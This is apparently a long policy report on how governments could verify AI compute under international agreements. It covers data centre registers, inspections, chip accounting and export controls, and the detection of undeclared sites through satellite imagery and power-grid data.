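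On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would make part of each entry public. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The database would issue an energy label for every reporting site, the first by 15 August 2027. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label would grade sites from A to G on measures such as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. InfoCom notes that total electricity consumption would stay off the label and that other data on individual sites would remain confidential. Outsiders would learn that a site exists and how efficient it is, but not how many chips it might hold.

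### Germany's national register

Germany collects data through its own register and sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Its 73% reporting rate was the highest in the EU, and having a national law and register before the first round may have helped. But EY, AIT and Borderstep also cite a commercial count of 529 German data centres, which would lower the rate to 63%.

*Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Radgen, Schuckert and colleagues, 2025), published by Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, describes the development of a German data centre register and a rating system for efficient data centres. The report shows a public dashboard with a view by two-digit postcode area, so readers can see roughly where data centres are without learning their addresses. A register of AI clusters could do the same and reserve full addresses for inspectors.

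A draft law under consultation in April 2026 would loosen some of the efficiency rules. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that monitors automated systems, objected that the draft would judge new data centres by their planned PUE instead of the PUE measured in operation. An AI register would also have to choose between planned and measured figures, and an inspector can check only the measured ones against a meter.

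### S.5054 as a disclosure scheme

Under the US Senate bill S.5054, large data centres would have to disclose far more to the public than under the other schemes. According to King & Spalding, their reports would include monthly water use, any power generated on site and the fuel stored there. New sites would report 180 days before opening, and all sites would then report yearly. Two federal agencies would put the reports online. The bill would also override confidentiality clauses in contracts, so landlords could no longer cite an agreement with a tenant as a reason not to report, as some did in Europe.

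The early deadline is valuable. A cluster that opens in January 2026 would normally first appear in the European database in May 2027. By then, 24,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could have finished four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Under S.5054, the authority would have learned of the site in mid-2025, during construction.

But the bill would not require chip counts, and an analyst could get only an upper limit from the electricity figures. The bill also leaves open which federal body would enforce the rules in states that choose not to. King & Spalding think the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

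### Checking the building and the chips

An inspector at the building with 24,000 H100s would start with the plans, then walk through every hall, measure the floor area and add up the capacity of the transformers and cooling equipment. Computing equipment that draws 30 megawatts needs about 36 megawatts once cooling and electrical losses are included. If the site can supply 60 megawatts, it has room for another 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. The extra capacity may be innocent, because operators install spare equipment in case some fails and often build for future growth. The European database records how much electrical and cooling backup each site has, and an AI register would benefit from including the same information.

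Inspectors would then check the chips. A random sample finds large errors, so they do not have to read every serial number. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 servers on the list are missing or contain different chips from those declared. Each has a 90% chance of being left out of a random sample of 300, so the chance that the sample misses all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only three servers are wrong, the sample misses all of them 73% of the time, but they hold just 24 chips. Because a server's label may not match what is inside, inspectors would also have servers report their chips' identities electronically, and would open a few to check. They can trace the network cables to see which racks form one cluster.

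Seals and cameras help show whether anything changes after the inspectors leave. A numbered seal on a rack breaks when someone opens the door, and a camera records who did it and what they carried. But if 5% of servers in a hall of this size need repair each year, technicians will break about three seals a week, and someone has to match each broken seal to a repair record.

Inspectors could make all of these checks with existing equipment. The main obstacles are legal access, cost, and the operator's worry that inspectors will see trade secrets. The checks can establish how many chips a site holds, but inspectors would learn almost nothing about what those chips are computing.

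### Comparing computation with declarations

The simplest way to check a site's use is to calculate how much computation it could have done in a given period and subtract what the operator declared:

unexplained computation = (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of rated speed × time) − declared computation

At 40% of rated speed, 24,000 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose the operator declares 5 × 10^25 for a training run and 1.5 × 10^25 for running finished models for customers. That leaves 10^25 FLOP unexplained, enough to reach the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

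Nobody knows exactly what share of their rated speed the chips reached. If they ran at 45%, the site could have performed 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which nearly doubles the unexplained amount. If they ran at 35%, the unexplained amount almost disappears. An error of five percentage points in either direction therefore changes the estimate by about as much compute as the training run the inspector is looking for. The inspector could narrow this uncertainty by timing the declared job on the site's own machines for an hour. Electricity meters also help, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. If an operator says that a third of the chips stood idle all quarter but the meter shows a steady 30 megawatts, the explanation is false.

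Meters and timing tests work today, but a meter can't distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one on the same chips, and the operator's own logs are only as trustworthy as the operator. Researchers are working on several ways to solve these problems.

In recomputation, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next on a trusted computer and checks that the results match. If the operator has falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. Recomputation tests whether the declared run took place as described, but the chips could also have done other work, so an inspector would still need the capacity calculation.

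Confidential computing is a chip feature that protects data during processing and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips support it, and operators can already use it on a limited scale to back up claims about less sensitive work. An adversarial state would want much stronger protection against tampering by the operator and spying by the inspector, which would require large investments in secure facilities and equipment.

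Other methods place less trust in the chip. Sensors can record its power draw from outside, and devices on the network can sample the traffic between machines. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* describes a system in which the operator cannot predict which network link the inspector will sample or when. They suggest starting with checks on the running of finished models, and relying on later audits of the models until methods for checking training are ready.

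Most of these methods are still being researched. At a workshop in May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, recomputation, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result mathematically without revealing the data behind it. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that a recurring theme was how to make such methods work under real-world constraints. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on an earlier meeting of about 40 people, describes the effort to build a field of AI verification as just beginning. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that many of the technologies they surveyed still had to be built or tested against attacks. A government that signed an agreement now could count a site's chips with some confidence, but would have to accept much weaker evidence about how they were used.

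### After a clean inspection

Suppose the inspectors find exactly 24,000 H100s and no spare halls, and the declared computation matches the site's capacity. They then have good evidence that the entry was correct on the day of the visit, and weaker evidence that the declared jobs account for the previous quarter. They have learned nothing about other sites, and what they know about this one can become outdated as soon as they leave.

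How quickly a checked entry goes out of date depends on the training run inspectors are worried about. Another 24,000 H100s, installed the day after a yearly inspection, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 120 days and be idle again long before the next visit. One unannounced visit on a random day of the year has about a 33% chance of falling within those 120 days. Four visits on independently chosen days raise the chance that at least one does to 80%, and six raise it to 91%. Continuous meter readings would be cheaper than six visits and could reveal the expansion, because doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the site's power use. Delivery records or cameras can also reveal an expansion.

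Late entries are harder to notice, because an authority can chase a missing form only if it already knows that the site exists. It can learn about sites from building permits and applications for grid connections. If it compared these with the register every quarter, it would find many late filers without visiting anyone, and most would probably be disorganised rather than dishonest.

An entry that names the wrong owner can go unnoticed for longer, because everything in the building may match the form. Inspectors find the error when they compare documents from different parties. The lease may name one company, the electricity contract a second and the invoice for the chips a third. Such differences often arise because a company uses subsidiaries, but the authority needs to know who the owner is before it can add up a company's holdings across sites.

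Undeclared halls on a declared campus leave physical evidence. Suppose a campus has two declared halls that use 36 megawatts each, but the meter at its main grid connection averages 95. The unexplained 23 megawatts could power and cool about 15,000 H100s. Inspectors can look for them only if they have the right to enter the whole campus, not just the declared halls. They also need to know about any generators on the site, since power produced there doesn't pass through the grid meter. These checks won't reveal an undeclared hall outside the campus with its own power supply.

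## Accounting for every AI chip in a territory

An undeclared hall that inspectors never visit still contains chips that came out of a factory and that somebody bought. A jurisdiction-wide account turns that history into a balance:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

unaccounted-for compute = expected stock − chips found in declared places

The opening stock is the number of chips already in the territory on the day the account begins. The account should have a separate balance for each chip model, converted to H100-equivalents at the end, because a hundred missing old chips and a hundred missing new ones represent very different amounts of computing power.

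### How the errors add up

Take the country with twelve declared data centres, which should hold 320,000 H100-equivalents and has declared 300,000. Suppose its authority estimates the terms as follows:

| Term | Estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 150,000 | ± 15,000 |
| Production | + 40,000 | ± 2,000 |
| Imports | + 150,000 | ± 7,500 |
| Exports | − 10,000 | ± 500 |
| Scrapped chips | − 10,000 | ± 3,000 |
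| Found in declared places | − 300,000 | ± 1,500 |
| Unaccounted-for compute | 20,000 | ± 17,200 |

If every error were in the same direction, they would add up to 29,500 chips, more than the 20,000 missing. Errors with unrelated causes partly cancel out, so statisticians combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives the 17,200 in the last row, and a range of 2,800 to 37,200 missing chips. At 40% of rated speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost three years on 2,800 chips and 78 days on 37,200.

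Most of the uncertainty comes from the error in the opening stock. Even a perfect count of the declared sites would leave the uncertainty at about 17,200, but halving the opening-stock error would cut it to 11,300. An authority with a limited budget should therefore go through old sales records before it pays for a second count of the declared sites.

The square-root rule fails if the errors share a cause. A government hiding chips would want to understate imports and overstate scrapping, both of which lower the expected stock. Discrepancies can also be innocent. If the exporting country records a chip on the day it leaves, and the importing country records it two weeks later when it clears customs, at 150,000 imports a year about 5,800 chips are missing from both countries' books at any moment.

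Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so the import term alone is uncertain by more than a million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. A 1% error in that total is 20,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the undeclared thirteenth building held.

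### Following chips from factory to scrapyard

Outsiders have to estimate chip production mostly from financial information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimating sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, because public data are fragmented and incomplete. A government that can demand factory records can count the chips directly.

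Under the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would start monitoring before chips are finished. They would follow the making of the processor and its memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. The early stages provide a check on the later ones. A silicon wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so 1,000 wafers yield 42,000 working chips if 70% of them work and 48,000 if 80% do. An inspector who knows only the number of wafers can't tell which total is right, but memory deliveries help. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If a packaging plant has received 4 million gigabytes and reports 42,000 finished chips, it should have 640,000 gigabytes left over, enough for another 8,000 chips. An inspector can check whether that memory is in storage.

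Few factories would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the memory those chips use. As a precedent, they cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left a missile factory. Chips are harder to recognise from outside than missiles, so weighing shipments at the factory exit would not be enough. The draft would require production to stop wherever inspectors could not track it.

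The MIRI agreement would use a register to track chips after they leave the factory. Each party would list its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, giving the location, type, number and networking of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval from the agreement's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move.

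These rules are meant to preserve the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has held a chip and where. Small gaps in this record add up. Suppose chips pass from the manufacturer to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and then a user, and each of the four handovers leaves a usable record 97% of the time. The authority can then follow only 0.97^4, or about 89%, of the chips to their users. Resale reporting closes some of these gaps if both buyer and seller have to report, because the authority can follow up when only one of them does.

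The account also needs a record of scrapped chips. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. The number of chips subtracted as scrapped is then as reliable as the certificates. Without such a rule, an owner can remove a chip from the expected stock just by saying it was scrapped.

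Holdings below the draft's 16-chip limit are not registered, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of such chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering these chips too, but did not expect there to be enough of them to justify it. An authority that takes the same approach has to estimate the number of permitted unregistered chips and subtract it from the balance, or they will appear as unaccounted-for compute.

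### Spot checks and what they miss

An authority with a chip register can test it by drawing serial numbers at random and sending inspectors to find those chips. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip when 1% are missing, the authority needs 299 random checks, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If 0.1% are missing, it needs 2,995. Dividing three by the missing share gives the approximate number of checks. The size of the register barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are about as informative for 2 million chips as for 100,000.

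The number of chips that could still be missing after every check succeeds depends on the size of the register. If the register lists 2 million chips, 300 successful checks show with 95% confidence that no more than about 20,000 are missing. Lowering that limit to 2,000 chips takes 3,000 successful checks, and lowering it to 200 takes 30,000.

Inspectors also have to sample each chip separately, because chips tend to disappear along with the server they are in. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would cover 304 chips with less work, but if 1% of the servers are missing, 38 random servers have only a 32% chance of including one of them.

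Real registers contain mistakes, so a large sample will nearly always contain some discrepancies. Suppose 3,000 checks find 12 chips missing. The best estimate is that 0.4% of registered chips are missing, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 0.7%. Someone has to trace all 12 to learn whether each is missing because of a typing error, an unreported repair or a move to an undeclared cluster.

None of these checks can detect a chip that was never registered, because inspectors draw the sample from the register. If a warehouse held 20,000 smuggled, unregistered H100s, the authority could check and find every registered chip in the country and still have no evidence of the smuggled ones.

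To test for missing entries, inspectors have to start from a list other than the register. They can draw 300 serial numbers at random from a factory's output and look each one up in the register. If all 300 appear, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that factory's chips are missing. The same test works for a distributor's invoices or the chips in a repair shop, but each test covers only the list it starts from, and inspectors have no output list for a factory they don't know about.

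### Location signals

Visiting thousands of chips is expensive, so several proposals would check their locations remotely. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the exchange takes 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

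Locating a chip to within several hundred kilometres can often show which country it is in, which is what an export-control authority most wants to know, but not which building. A missing response is also ambiguous, because someone may have switched the chip off, stored it as a spare or sent it for repair. If 2% of 2 million registered chips don't respond on an ordinary day, that is 40,000 chips, twice the number in the warehouse of smuggled chips.

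The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for building such signals into exported chips. It argues that they protect owners' privacy and let the United States avoid choosing between broad export bans and large-scale diversion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the added functions could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips.

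Scher and colleagues treat location signals as a supplement. Today's chips would need a software update to send them, and owners could decline it. Governments could, however, bundle the update with security fixes that owners want. Scher and colleagues also doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a capable state, and they cite an estimate that on-chip monitoring able to withstand it would take two to five years.

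### Chips sold before the register began

The chips already in a territory when the accounting begins are hard to count because they left the factory before anyone had to record where they went. Appendix D of the MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for counting them. Owners would report what they have, and authorities would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records, which would protect commercial secrets but make it easier for a dishonest government to choose what to show them.

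Sales records usually identify the first buyer, so they work best for large customers that kept their chips. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for a national authority looking for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, and only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For small holdings, they suggest paying people to come forward. A government could buy the chips outright, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to a monitored site. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them later.

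The appendix sets a target date for each size of cluster. The last column shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each size range would need to perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount the agreement prohibits, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of rated speed:

| Clusters above this many H100-equivalents | Authorities should have found them by | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
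| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two columns match closely. A cluster of 1,000 chips that started a prohibited run on the first day would come under monitoring just before it finished. But a cluster of 9,000 has the same ten-day target and could finish in 1.3 days, so the schedule protects only against clusters near the bottom of each range. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the 9,000 chips would need about 130 days.

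The dates in the appendix's schedule also conflict with the treaty text, which gives every party 120 days to locate and consolidate all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A government that followed the schedule in good faith could be in breach of the treaty for more than a year and a half.

Most chips would be on the register early, because a few very large sites hold most of the compute. Chips that predate the register would also make up a shrinking share of capacity as new ones were added. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the older chips would make up 30% of total capacity after one year and 9% after two. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the shares would be 40% and 16%. However, the number of untraced old chips would fall only as they wore out or someone found them,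 and 20,000 untraced H100s could still do as much computation as before.

### Moving chips to monitored sites

The MIRI draft goes further than an inventory and would gather nearly all AI chips into sites that inspectors can reach and monitor continuously. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with added cameras and seals. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Companies would still own their chips. If a party spread its chips over too many places to monitor, the technical body could demand further consolidation.

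Consolidating chips makes them easier to account for because inspectors have to count them in fewer places and any chip outside a monitored site stands out. A second purpose, according to Scher and colleagues, is to make the chips easier to destroy if a party breaks the agreement, which they see as a deterrent. But this may make a government less willing to sign if it already fears giving an adversary a list of targets.

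They regard consolidation as the only feasible option at present, other than destroying the chips, because inspectors can't verify remotely what current hardware is doing. If tamper-resistant monitoring becomes available, chips could stay where they are. If inspectors couldn't monitor production or prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips altogether, which would make the production term zero but also give up all the uses those chips could have had.

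### Plan A and its 98.5%

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that contains Plan A, also aims to monitor nearly all chips, but it would let their number keep growing. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and a buyer would need government permission to resell. An authority could then use the three registers to compare what a factory shipped with what a buyer received and what a data centre installed.

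The United States and China would run the system jointly. They would tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers, trace existing chips through customer records, and bring new and old chips into data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. It concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites.

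Plan A estimates how much compute China could acquire through a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute, with 80% confidence, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

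In late 2025 China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, around an eighth of the world's total of about 15.7 million. If that ratio still held when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 11% of China's, and American auditors would have seen 89% of China's chips rather than the claimed 98.5%. At the optimistic end, 0.1% of the world's compute would be 0.8% of China's, and the claim would hold.

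Even these small percentages could amount to a large number of chips. A world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents fits the estimate well, since the median of 1.5 million would be 0.75% of that stock, in the middle of the range. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world would reach 200 million in the second half of 2028. An untracked 1.5% would then be 3 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of all those that existed in late 2025, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 hours. The optimistic 0.1% would be 200,000, which could perform the same computation in two weeks.

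Plan A can tolerate such a gap because the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project of that size to need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead, but a treaty that tried to prevent every training run above a fixed limit could not. The estimate is tentative. Team members write in the post that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, and a reply below it adds that the median does not account for the chance of detection.

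### National caps and export conditions

No government keeps a public balance of this kind, but US export policy has produced parts of one. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in its last days, in January 2025. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes it as the most comprehensive US attempt until then to regulate global access to computing power. The rule divided countries into three tiers, exempted close allies from most restrictions and set national caps on chip exports to the middle tier.

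A cap needs much less information than a full account. If a country had an allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents, BIS would add up the exports it had licensed and stop approving more once they reached the limit. It would not need to know how many chips the country had at the start, how many it had bought elsewhere or how many had since left the country.

The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew it that spring and promised something much simpler. A possible replacement reached the White House for review in February 2026. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* reports that it might have made exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on the buying country investing in US data centres or giving security guarantees. The Commerce Department then withdrew that plan too.

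Conditions on individual sales have replaced national caps. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the administration would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, with a 25% payment to the United States. Under conditions that took effect in January 2026, chip makers must identify their customers, show that those customers identify their own, and vouch for the physical security of the chips. A third-party laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed their reported performance. These conditions create a paper trail two steps long for any trade that takes place, but by the autumn there was little trade because Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

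A register can list a correct serial number beside the wrong owner if no one verifies who is ultimately behind a purchase. In TheBlaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who helped design the Biden-era controls, warns that guidance issued in 2026 did not restore a requirement for chip manufacturers outside the United States to make this check.

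Congress may soon require location verification for exported chips. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would give exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with it, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere its licence did not allow. A House committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A June amendment from Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, is more cautious and would start with an assessment of which mechanisms could work.

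The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November. In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The negotiators had not published the final text, so the 180-day deadline may have changed.

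If it passes, the act will improve estimates of where exported American chips are, but not of how many chips either country makes and keeps at home.

### What counts as a territory

A company can own chips in another country or rent them there, and foreigners can rent chips at home without leaving their offices. An account therefore needs a rule for which chips belong to a country. The three obvious rules are to count by location, by the nationality of the owner or by the nationality of the user. Here they are for a country with 320,000 H100-equivalents inside its borders:

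| Chips | Number | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, domestic owner and user | 230,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At home, domestic owner, foreign user | 60,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At home, foreign owner and user | 30,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Abroad, domestic owner and user | 40,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abroad, foreign owner, domestic user | 80,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Total counted | | 320,000 | 330,000 | 350,000 |

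The totals are close, but only 230,000 chips are included in both the first and the last. Two governments could agree on a limit of 350,000 chips and count quite different chips towards it.

Location is the best basis for the balance. A chip is in one place at a time, so two countries wouldn't both count it, whereas counting by owner could include a joint venture's chips in both countries' totals. Customs officers record chips that cross a border, but not remote use of them, and inspectors' legal powers usually end at the border. Each chip's entry would also list its owner and main users, and companies would separately declare the chips they own or rent abroad. In the table, that declaration would cover 120,000 chips, and the authority could check it only with help from the countries where the chips are.

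Disputed territories need their own arrangement. The most important is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest treating it as the nuclear inspection system does. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Recent US rules consider who uses the chips as well as where they are. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve such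 a company. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let the department directly license remote use of the chips.

The MIRI draft would let people in non-member countries rent chips inside member states, on the grounds that inspectors would monitor those chips whoever used them. It also leaves open the option of banning non-members from remote access entirely. Chips rented in a country outside the agreement would be neither monitored nor counted.

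Rented compute is hard to count in chips because a customer may use 10,000 this month and none the next. Chip-hours are a better unit. At 40% of rated speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, regardless of how many chips the customer rents at once. Cloud companies already record hours of use for billing, and they could report every customer above, say, 10 million H100-hours a year. A customer who rented 9 million from each of eight companies in different countries would stay below that threshold everywhere, and the authorities would notice only if they pooled their records and recognised the same customer behind all eight accounts.

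## Finding data centres that nobody declared

An authority may learn from a chip account that 20,000 H100-equivalents are missing, but not where they are. If they are H100s running in one building, they draw about 26 megawatts, or 31 with cooling. The building needs transformers and cooling equipment sized for that load, 2,500 servers, and people to install and run them. Each of these can leave evidence. An inspectorate can collect some of it alone, and some only with the host government's help.

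### Satellite and infrared images

Satellite images show only the outside of a building, so analysts look for equipment on or around it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units beside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but a government can close its airspace to them, whereas satellites don't need permission from the country below.

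Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how these features fade as sites get smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

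A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward features.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report a test of software that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit comes from this one analysis, and four small sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites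 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide.

False alarms are a problem even for good software. Suppose a country has 200,000 large commercial and industrial buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts then have about 2,000 buildings to check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what a trained analyst can learn from ordinary daylight images of two sites whose locations were already public. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the operator Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the analyst identified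 a third substation about the same size as a neighbouring one rated at 150 megawatts. The local utility's announcements confirmed that it would supply about that much.

The study concludes that images are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Large data halls can look too generic to recognise without a tip, and cloud can hide a region for long periods. Commercial images also cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a country of 500,000 square kilometres would cost $7.5 million at the lowest price and $150 million at $300. A government could pay that, but it would need to repeat the pass to notice changes.

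The best time to look for an undeclared data centre is before the chips arrive. At Ajman, fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, and the building was still unfinished in November 2025. Construction can therefore give inspectors far more time than the 145 days that 20,000 H100s would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with 10-metre pixels, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. They are of little help if the operator uses an existing building.

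Infrared cameras can detect a site's heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers them particularly promising because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. The Federation of American Scientists did not test them, but notes that the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, probably enough to pick out individual buildings. A hot building could also be a factory, so heat may be more useful for showing whether a suspected data centre is running. Analysts can sometimes tell this from daylight images too. Epoch AI judged that one building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because spinning cooling fans had left coloured smears in the image.

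Images can also show roughly how big a site is. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and converts the result into electrical power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the building with the missing chips, that would mean a range of 19 to 36 megawatts. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

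### Power-grid data

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use less at night, but a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that 5,000 need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. They doubt that 6 megawatts is enough to reveal a secret site.

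Inspectors need records for individual grid connections, because national totals are too coarse to reveal one building. Suppose a country's power stations produce 30 gigawatts on average and 6% of that, or 1,800 megawatts, is lost in the wires. The hidden building's 31 megawatts is less than 2% of those losses, and smaller than an ordinary error in estimating them. The connection records belong to utilities, so inspectors need the host state's cooperation unless another country obtains the records by espionage. The records also cover only power that comes through the grid.

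A large constant load still has many innocent explanations. In 2023 the researchers Pilz and Heim estimated that there were about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, with a range of 335 to 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the count was probably too low because it missed corporate and Chinese sites. The nearest current figure is the 5,000 facilities covered by the research firm SemiAnalysis' commercial model, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). That total has no 10-megawatt cut-off, so it can't be used to measure growth since 2023. Most data centres also do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the industry's electricity went to other computing.

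Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, which is what 58,000 H100s would draw. A 1-megawatt load could also be a hotel or a cold store, and at 0.1 megawatts the United States alone has millions of customers with similar loads.

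### How efficient chips shrink the signal

The power needed for a given amount of computation depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis and the largest known AI data centre, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for the Inner Mongolian site, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

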